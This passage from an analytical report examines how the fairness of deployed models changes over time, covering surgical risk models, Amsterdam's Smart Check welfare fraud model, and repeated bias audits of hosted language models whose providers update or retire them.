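In the pneumonia model, accuracy also fell for both groups, but it fell faster for Black patients and the gap widened. In the 2013 test, accuracy had been 1.3 percentage points higher for Black patients. The faster decline would at first have narrowed that gap, so the gap probably closed and then reopened with accuracy lower for Black patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap.

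Calibration gaps by race were generally stable whether or not the models were updated, apart from a rise in 2023 in the pneumonia and readmission models. An auditor who checked only calibration would have noticed little for nine years, while Black patients' share of false alarms was growing.

### Gaps by sex and the effect of updating

Women had lower rates of all three outcomes than men. A model that uses the same cut-off for everyone will therefore tend to flag a smaller share of women than of men, so fewer women get false alarms but more of those who fall ill are missed. The initial test showed this pattern for readmission and pneumonia.

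| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's accuracy minus men's, 2013 | 12.5 points | 9.6 points | 9.0 points |
| Women's true positive rate minus men's, 2013 | No clear difference | −13.8 points | −17.9 points |
| Accuracy gap in the original model, 2014–2023 | Widened | Widened | Widened |
| Years of recalibration | 2014, 2018 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |
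| Accuracy gap with updating | Widened less | Returned close to its initial size | Widened about as much |

The models were so much more accurate for women at the start that, when the accuracy gaps widened, they almost certainly widened in women's favour. If flagged patients get extra monitoring, men are more likely to get it unnecessarily, and women who need it are more likely to miss out. If surgeons refuse to operate on flagged patients, men are more likely to be refused because of a false alarm.

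For pneumonia, Davis and colleagues tested whether the trend in the accuracy gap differed between the original and updated versions and found no sign that it did (P-values of 0.73 to 0.75). This test is better evidence than their discussion, where they say that updating eased some of the drift in the gap.

The original readmission model had been identifying a growing share of the patients who were later readmitted. Updating it restored accuracy and calibration but cut that share to below its 2013 level. A hospital that reported only the accuracy gap could have presented the update as a clear improvement.

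Over the ten years, the original pneumonia model became less fair between the sexes in accuracy but fairer in calibration. The calibration gap narrowed because calibration worsened for men and held steady for women, for whom it had been slightly poorer to begin with. When updating repaired the men's calibration, the gap returned to roughly its original size.

### Why an update for everyone can favour the larger group

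The simpler corrections work on the log-odds of each prediction, where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk)

The software fits one value of a and one of b to all recent patients together. Men had 91% of the operations in this cohort, so errors in the predictions for men largely determine both values.

Suppose a model overstates every man's risk by 2 percentage points and is right on average about women. If 91% of patients are men, the average overstatement is 0.91 × 2, or about 1.8 points. Subtracting 1.8 points from everyone's predicted risk leaves men's predictions only 0.2 points too high but makes women's 1.8 points too low on average. This update improves overall calibration but makes the model's predictions worse for women on average. With equal numbers of men and women, the same method would subtract 1 point, leaving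 men's predictions 1 point too high and women's 1 point too low on average.

Davis and colleagues think the imbalance in numbers between men and women probably explains why updating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men. A uniform shift or stretch of the predicted risks also keeps patients in the same order, so at a given cut-off it has the same effect as moving the cut-off for everybody. It cannot help if the model has become worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients in one group. That may be why updating made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and White patients but left the gap between them.

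### How much weight the findings bear

No surgeon saw these predictions. The team rebuilt the models from published descriptions, had to approximate some of the inputs, and trained on one year of data from a population that was 91% male. The results show that this type of model can drift, but not that the College's calculator has drifted. The College has since switched the calculator to a new learning algorithm.

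The study was exploratory, and the team judged some of the trends partly by eye. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, but they used a stricter threshold than usual (P < 0.01). Nine metrics, three outcomes and two pairs of groups give 54 gaps, so chance alone should produce fewer than one spurious trend at that threshold. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why the accuracy gap by sex widened in all three original models. The isolated results, such as the race gap for pneumonia, deserve more caution.

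Some groups were too small to follow. Native American and Alaska Native patients had 11,396 operations in ten years, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall rate, around seven operations a quarter would have led to pneumonia.

The study also provides no evidence about harm to patients. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs the calculator's percentage to be right, which depends on calibration, and the race gaps in calibration were steady for most of the decade. The accuracy gap would matter more in a hospital that gave extra care to everyone above a risk cut-off, but its effect would still depend on how much the care helped and whether staff gave it to the patients the model flagged. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that a model's effects on patients can also become less fair over time, which their data could not capture.

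### Retraining a model for children with diabetes

Recalibration is a mild form of updating. Many providers retrain the whole model and must decide which data to use. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared four policies for updating a model that predicts which weeks will bring repeated severe hyperglycaemia (very high blood sugar) to children and young people with type 1 diabetes. They used four US datasets with 496 participants under 20 and about 11,300 weekly observations, and split each dataset into six chronological batches. One policy left the model unchanged. The other three retrained it at each step on the latest batch, on a random sample of past data, or on all past data.

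The table gives the average difference in true positive rate between the two groups in each comparison, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Never retrained | Latest batch | Sample of past data | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Younger and older | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregivers' education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

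Retraining on all past data did better than leaving the model unchanged in every row. Bilionis and colleagues also conclude that training on only the latest batch consistently worsened disparities. The averages only partly support this, because that policy had the smallest gap between male and female participants.

They also counted flips, cases in which two successive versions of the model gave opposite predictions from the same week's data. Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped at an update. More than a fifth of predictions flipped for 5.4% of children from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older children, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. A child's risk label could therefore change when nothing about the child had changed, and a comparison of error rates would not reveal it.

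One possible safeguard is to let the model withhold a prediction when a case looks too unlike its training data. But this also affected income groups unequally. The model withheld more than a tenth of the weekly predictions for 8.4% of lower-income children, compared with 5.3% of higher-income children.

These numbers are small for such fine comparisons, and the model was weak. It ranked a high-risk week above a low-risk one about 59% to 65% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. The gaps are also absolute values, which biases them, as Ceross and Zhu explain. Even if two groups have identical true rates, a sample will show some difference between them, and without their signs these chance differences don't cancel out. In their example, the original model treats both groups alike and an update opens a true gap of 5 points. With 500 cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, the original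 appears to have a gap of about 2 points, so the update seems on average to have added only 3. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce this bias.

### Warning models in daily use

Some hospitals have checked models in use, and one of the more reassuring results concerns CHARTwatch. It warns staff on general medical wards at a large academic hospital that a patient is likely to die or need intensive care. According to *From compute to care* (2022), the system ran for 99.6% of a 584-day period. An evaluation covering late 2020 to mid-2022 found that its sensitivity (true positive rate) was broadly similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood, but false alarms were more common among the oldest patients.

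The evaluation also covered the care patients received, which the veterans' study could not. Among high-risk patients who were homeless, the share with a new order recording their wishes about resuscitation rose from 2.7% before deployment to 27.5% after it, with no significant change among other patients. Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, and no group's change could be clearly distinguished from chance. The hospital had no reliable data on race and used neighbourhood measures instead. The evaluation compared one period before deployment with one after, so it offers little evidence on whether performance stayed even across groups.

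A finding of "no significant difference" can also hide a large gap. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) describes a warning model in a children's intensive care unit that detected 83% of critical deteriorations among White patients and 57% among Black patients. There were so few Black patients that the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), so the paper concludes that the model "exhibited fairness". A 26-point gap with that much uncertainty is a reason to collect more data.

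In North West London, a public health body commissioned a model to find people with undiagnosed high blood pressure, partly to reduce health inequalities. *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* (Ihenetu, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2026) checked the model's predictions for 1.8 million patients one year after its release in May 2023, but could establish the outcome for only 19% of them. The model had flagged 96% of people in their seventies, but only 17 of the 485,253 people in their thirties. Doctors diagnosed at least 1,288 people in their thirties that year, so the model found at most about 1.3% of them. A count of flags by age would have shown this problem on the first day.

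Hospitals that buy a model may have to do such checks themselves. Epic, a supplier of health records software, released its Deterioration Index in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Byrd and colleagues, 2023) tested it at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. Measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who had not disclosed their ethnicity. Byrd and colleagues point out that Epic did not report performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

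A hospital that finds a gap in a product like this may be unable to close it, because the licence can forbid local recalibration or retraining. It can still complain to the supplier or switch the model off. Davis, Walsh and Matheny cite a proprietary tool that was deactivated because of local drift, but they found no agreed guidance on whether or when a loss of fairness should lead a hospital to deactivate a model.

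## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, corrected before its pilot and biased the other way in use

Amsterdam's welfare department built its own model, Smart Check, to check benefit applications, so no supplier's licence could stop it from correcting the model or switching it off. It also had data on applicants' sex and nationality, which it used to measure fairness before release and in live use. An early test showed bias against migrants and men. The city corrected the bias against migrants, but a live pilot in 2023 showed bias against women and Dutch nationals, and the city abandoned the project that November.

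Officials had good reason to be careful after an earlier scandal over childcare benefits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the Dutch authorities, using an algorithm that built risk profiles, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

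### How Smart Check scored applications

In the old process, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, hoping to run fewer investigations, find errors in a larger share of them and save €2.4 million a year.

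Smart Check used 15 features of each application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to leave out features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

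Employees decided what happened to an application after the model flagged it. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether the application deserved investigation. A second then investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The false positive rate divides the same number of people by only those in the group who did not warrant investigation. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) advised the city's developers to choose a metric by asking which groups a model might harm and how. With Smart Check, the main harm was an investigation without cause, and equal false positive shares would spread that burden evenly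 across groups.

Officials considered the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, but rejected it because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than its overall effect on vulnerable groups. There is a case for using it, though, because equal false discovery rates across groups amount to predictive parity, a common fairness criterion.

Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent it tests to run and received totals for each group. These are the results for the original model.

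| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group the model treated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Three of the metrics show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so a city that had chosen the false discovery rate as its metric could have reported a bias against Dutch applicants.

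The table also implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the sample and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. The false positive share equals (1 − base rate) × false positive rate, so when base rates differ, equal shares require unequal false positive rates. If the city had equalised the shares at 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant. Equal shares on the city's metric therefore mean that unjustified investigations are spread evenly over whole groups, but not over the people in them who have done nothing wrong.

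### The first test and the correction

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that the model would affect citizens' fundamental rights and that using it was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other features from the model but continued the project.

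In May 2022 the city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

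The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' errors were biased in the opposite direction, falling more often on women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, changing how much each past application counted during training. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications that were in order.

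In a common version of this method, the weight is the number of such cases expected if nationality and errors were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants had made errors. The expected number is 50 in each group, so each non-Western case with an error gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each Western case with an error gets 50/40, or 1.25. The weighted error rate is then the same in both groups, so a feature no longer predicts errors just because it is linked to nationality.

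Reweighting nearly closed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. It did not remove the bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, and it widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened an existing gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

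Simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) show that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates. According to the same paper, it may correct a harm when the records undercount a group's true cases. The effect of reweighting in Amsterdam therefore depended partly on how accurately past investigators had judged each group, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

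Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, criticised the correction in a letter to officials. He warned that a model with less bias against migrants overall could still treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unfairly, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The finding about parents supports the general point that correcting one gap can widen another that nobody is measuring.

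### The pilot

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. The city stated in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also promised that, to ensure quality and fairness, the model would be "closely monitored during the pilot" and in regular use if the pilot succeeded.

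Sources give different dates for the pilot. The register entry gives April to July 2023, Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and a later City of Amsterdam summary that also covers the final evaluation gives April to August. The City's dates are probably the best guide to the full period.

During the pilot the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city had hoped to reduce investigations, but they increased and were about as likely as before to find a problem. The reweighted model had passed the city's bias test but failed in its first months of live use. The change was much more abrupt than the drift in the veterans' surgical models, and an annual check would have come after the pilot ended.

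The City of Amsterdam gives a milder account of the evaluation. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of bias is compatible with the city's, because a gap can appear in the results and still be too uncertain to establish discrimination. Their accounts of performance are harder to reconcile. The journalists' account deserves more weight because it rests on more detailed figures, although Lighthouse Reports warns that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran the analysis.

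Lighthouse Reports also found that once the model had fully replaced the old screening in the pilot, the city could no longer compare the model's errors with those of caseworkers who screened applications themselves. The Pulitzer Center story says that a human reviewed the same applications. This may be the check described in the register entry, in which employees looked at applications after the model had labelled them. Such a check can show that a flag was wrong, but not whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

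Without that comparison, the 22% gap is hard to interpret. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women more often than men, so women might have fared as badly or worse under the old process in 2023. The city could have kept a comparison group by sending a random share of applications to caseworkers who did not see the model's score. Some applicants would then have faced the old process and its biases, but the city would have learned whether the model was an improvement.

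### Why the bias changed direction

A cut-off that was too low probably explains much of the rise in investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. If the scores were calibrated to a population in which half the cases were worth investigating, the standard correction for a 7% base rate turns a score of 0.56 into a risk of about 9%. Selecting people with a 56% risk would have required a cut-off of about 0.94. This calculation probably overstates the problem, since investigations in the pilot were about as likely as before to find something. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low and says the city could easily have raised it.

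The lower base rate does not explain the reversed nationality gap so easily. Under Asiaee and Aryan's theorem, false positive rates stay the same when only the base rates change. Suppose the corrected model had false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants, which would have made it wrongly flag the same share of each group in the earlier sample. If only 7% of live applicants in each group were worth investigating, it would wrongly flag 24% of all Dutch applicants and 32% of all non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, so something besides the base rate must have changed, unless the result was due to chance. Changing the cut-off can also change the gap between groups. Recalculating the pilot results at higher cut-offs would show whether the reversal persisted.

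Another possibility is that the reweighting overcorrected. If the link between nationality and recorded errors was weaker in 2023 than in the training data, the weights could have biased the model in the opposite direction. This could explain the nationality gap, but it doesn't explain the gap between men and women well. The city did not reweight by sex, and the bias against men remained after the correction. That bias reversed only when the city moved from testing to live use.

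The change in measured bias may have come from the people who judged the flagged applications. In the test, experts re-examined applications knowing that their findings would not affect anyone, while in the pilot, enforcement staff judged live cases. If the two groups applied different standards, the measured bias could have changed even if the model flagged the same kinds of people. Having two reviewers judge the same applications independently, without seeing the score, would show how much the labels depended on the reviewer.

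The applicants may also have changed. The last application in the test dated from March 2022, at least a year before the pilot. The training data were even less representative of ordinary applicants, because they covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. The city could compare applicants' features across the datasets without waiting for outcomes. This would show whether the applicants had changed, but not whether the same features still predicted the same errors.

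Chance is also hard to rule out. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The actual figures may differ, and the uncertainty with them, but the example shows why the city could find a sizeable gap and still call its bias analysis inconclusive.

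The evidence therefore suggests that the cut-off contributed to the extra investigations and that reweighting alone does not explain the reversed bias. It is not enough to separate the effects of different applicants, different labelling and chance.

### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". De Koning and others on the team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to test and refine the model. In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it inevitably risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

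Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The developers of the warning model for a children's intensive care unit, by contrast, had treated an uncertain gap as evidence of fairness. Amsterdam's standard would have been hard for any model to meet with only 1,600 cases, but it put the burden of proof on the city rather than on the applicants.

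Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* treats the case as a failure, arguing that Amsterdam followed every piece of advice on responsible AI and still produced a biased system that was no more effective than its caseworkers. The system wrongly flagged real applicants, and the Participation Council had warned against the project a year before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

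The case can also count as a success for monitoring. The city kept its promise to check the model's fairness in use, found a problem and withdrew the model within about three months of the pilot's end. The OECD's definition of the lifecycle includes retirement, so withdrawing an unfair system is one way to meet a continuing obligation.

The second reading is more convincing if the obligation is to keep checking and act on the results. Amsterdam did not keep the model fair, but it stopped relying on a test once live use had contradicted it. Stopping was unusually easy for the city because the model was still on trial, the old process was available, and the city estimated that it had spent only about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. An agency that had dismissed its caseworkers years earlier would have had fewer options.

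Withdrawing the model did not make the treatment of applicants fair, because the city returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to this biased process was itself a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the Participation Council had always said so.

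Alderman Groot Wassink wrote in a 2024 letter to the city council (City of Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*) that the city could not entirely prevent human bias, because every person has it. The letter also announced a pilot that would add random checks to the checks prompted by suspicion. Random checks also reach people nobody suspects, so with enough of these checks the city could estimate how often each group makes errors and how many errors its caseworkers miss.

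## Language models that their providers change after an audit

Amsterdam owned Smart Check, so the model changed only when the city changed it. Many organisations instead rent a large language model, a general-purpose system, trained on text, that can read an application and return a decision. Their software sends each request through an API, a connection to a named model on the provider's computers. The provider can change or withdraw the model behind that name without asking the organisations that use it.

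Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same fairness audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 to examine how changes to a hosted model affect such an audit. Hosted models were already known to change. Facchini cites early work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large differences between March and June 2023 in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. Those models are now outdated, and the three researchers did not study what such changes mean for an audit that someone has already relied on.

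### An audit with invented founders

In Facchini's audit, each model played a venture capitalist. It read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool that gave the founder's name, pronouns and university, then answered whether it would invest and how much, in euros. The pitches differed only in the founder's details.

The design was factorial, so every value of each characteristic appeared with every value of the others. Two genders, six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma), three names for each combination of gender and origin, two levels of university prestige and three university countries made 216 founders. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each model judged every founder 25 times, which took 5,400 calls. The first wave tested four models and the second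 tested six. In the third, six models judged six pitches each, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

Since each name appeared equally often with both kinds of university, names cannot explain a difference between founders from elite universities and other founders. The test also does not require data on true outcomes, so an auditor can repeat it at any time. The checks on surgical models had to wait 30 days for data on which patients had died or fallen ill.

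Facchini reports each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary:

d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 offered elite founders €16,950 more on average. Founders whom the model refused counted as receiving zero. The standard deviation was about €36,000, which gives an effect size (d) of 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

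### The same model name a year later

Of the four models from 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name in September 2026. Its full name ends in a date, which marks a snapshot, a version meant to stay fixed. Both waves used identical prompts, so differences in the prompts cannot explain a change in the answers. The prompts cover five of the nine effects that Facchini tested.

| Effect in GPT-4.1 (Cohen's d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
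|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| University in China rather than the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK rather than the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Taken together, the nine effects differed between the two Septembers (p = 0.005). The elite premium fell from about 15% more money to about 12%, and the premium for French names disappeared. The model's results hardly changed over the next five weeks, so ordinary fluctuation is a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

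The evidence for any single change is weaker. The 5,400 answers involve only 36 names, with 150 answers each. If a model favours the name Marie Martin, that affects all 150 of her answers, and a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence. Facchini therefore ran a stricter test with the name as its unit. None of the nine changes was significant in that test after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.585 for the elite premium and 0.131 for French names). The test is stricter than necessary for the elite premium, because every name appeared with both kinds of university, but it is the right one for French names, because that comparison rests on six French names and six American ones.

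Several moderate changes can be jointly significant even if none is significant alone. But the joint p-value comes from a standard F test, which tends to produce too many false positives with as few as 36 names. The evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern changed is reasonable but somewhat weaker than p = 0.005 suggests.

Most of the decline in the elite premium came from Harvard's advantage over Utah, which fell from €29,269 to €17,629. Oxford's advantage over Sussex and Tsinghua's over Harbin barely changed, and the premium for women did not detectably change. An auditor who had tested GPT-4.1 only for sex discrimination could still have relied on the 2025 result a year later, but could not have known this without repeating the test.

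### Three missing models and four successors

Facchini could not repeat the audit in the same way on the other three models. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired the November 2024 version of Mistral Large, and Together AI no longer offered DeepSeek-V3.1 through the service the audit had used. An organisation that had built on one of these models would have had to switch, most likely to the provider's successor model, so Facchini compared each original with its successor.

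| Provider | Original and successor | Elite premium (d) | Elite premium (euros) | Premium for women (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.19 → 0.54 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

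Every successor still favoured elite founders, and the overall pattern of effects differed from the original model's in all four pairs. Whether the premium for elite founders appears to have grown or shrunk can depend on whether a report gives the effect size (d) or the gap in euros. Mistral's d more than doubled while its gap in euros fell slightly, because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's d hardly changed while its gap in euros nearly doubled.

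DeepSeek's premium for elite founders also shifted, mostly from how much they received to whether they were funded. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among those it funded, gave them €30,435 more. The new model funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts given to funded founders would have recorded a large improvement, although the gap in funding rates had grown almost fivefold. The overall funding rates imply that the new model funded about 91% of elite founders, up from 62%, while the share for other founders barely moved from about 56%.

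Only DeepSeek's changes in the elite premium and in the premium for women remained statistically significant after correction across all four pairs. The change in the premium for women matters more for discrimination law, which commonly covers sex but not the university someone attended.

Facchini measured both OpenAI models on the same day in 2026. The other original models were measured in 2025 and their successors in 2026, so something else that changed during the year could have caused part of those differences. This possibility matters for explaining what caused them, but it matters less to a fund that has an audit of the old model and now runs the new one.

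### Repeats after five weeks and on other pitches

The October repeats show how stable the results are over a much shorter time. GPT-4.1, the new DeepSeek model and the new Mistral model showed no change that remained significant after correction. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model added to the audit in 2026, did show one. Its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 and almost doubled in euros, from about €37,000 to about €71,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell by half, from 0.34 to 0.17, but the change was not significant in the name-level test. The premium had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run.

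These swings make the result for GPT-4.1 harder to interpret. Results for two of the five models that Facchini could retest changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's had in a year. Each model was retested only once, so nobody knows how much a model's results normally vary between runs, and a single run may describe some models poorly even on the day of the audit.

The October wave also tested whether the premium depended on the business. Besides the language tool, the models judged delivery software, a bookkeeping tool, an energy monitor for buildings, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for children's clothes. The elite premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the premium varied more across pitches, and in each of the other five models the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest.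 Every model received the pitches in the same order, so some of this variation could be drift during the run.

### What providers promise before they change a model

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, and coded 43 passages. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes to it. The notice periods appear in documentation, which a provider can edit at any time.

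| Company | Stated minimum notice for generally available models | Notice given for models in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None needed yet for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date on record for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

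Facchini stresses that OpenAI and Mistral, in the two cases that allowed a comparison, gave half the notice that their own policies promise. OpenAI's published retirement schedule confirms this for GPT-4.1, which got three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. The same schedule shows exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, so the short notice was not OpenAI's general practice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 60 to 62 days' notice for each model the company has announced for retirement since April 2026, which is consistent with the shorter notice it promises. The page also lists tentative dates, usually a year after release, before which Anthropic does not expect to retire newer models.

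A redirect is harder to notice than a retirement, because requests to a retired model eventually fail. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google announced that requests for it would automatically go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who missed the announcement would have kept getting answers. According to Facchini, Google disclosed the switch only in its changelog, not in the model's responses. However, Facchini's October wave requested Gemini 3.8 Flash by name, so it did not test what a redirected response contains.

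Many providers also offer aliases, general names that switch to a newer model when one comes out. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that an alias may expose customers to "silent updates in model behavior and pricing" and advises them to name an exact version. Even an exact version may not always behave the same way. Facchini found that OpenAI changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, and that Anthropic's promise of fixed versions does not cover routing, safety filters or default settings.

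A model's retirement date can also depend on who sells access to it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, lists the same GPT-4.1 snapshot for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's shutdown date.

### The argument that a bias outlasts the evidence for it

Facchini draws these results together in a theory of "evidence anchoring". Anchoring depends on where a bias resides and who controls changes to the model. A bias may belong to one model or to a whole class of models, perhaps because providers train them on similar data. Either the organisation using the model or a third party may control changes to it. If a provider hosts the model and the bias is common to the class, the provider can replace the model and the bias will remain, but the audit will describe a model that nobody uses any more. The audit result therefore applies only until the provider changes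 the model, and the provider alone decides when that happens.

The second half of this argument is stronger, because three of the four audits from 2025 described models that were no longer available in the same way, however one interprets the p-values. The evidence about what happened to the model in the fourth audit is weaker. Facchini did not record which model answered in the first wave, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from that month, so the only evidence of its identity is the code that sent the requests. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or replaced the model behind the name, and the outputs cannot show which.

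The claim that the bias belongs to the class has a narrower basis. Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it was large and present in all the models, so finding it in their successors is a limited test of the claim. The premium also doesn't involve a protected trait, an investor might defend it on economic grounds, and Facchini does not claim that it is unfair. Facchini acknowledges that the theory came after the first two waves, so those data can't independently confirm it, and only the prediction about other pitches came before the data used to test it.

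To test for racial bias in hiring, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured applicants with Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones.

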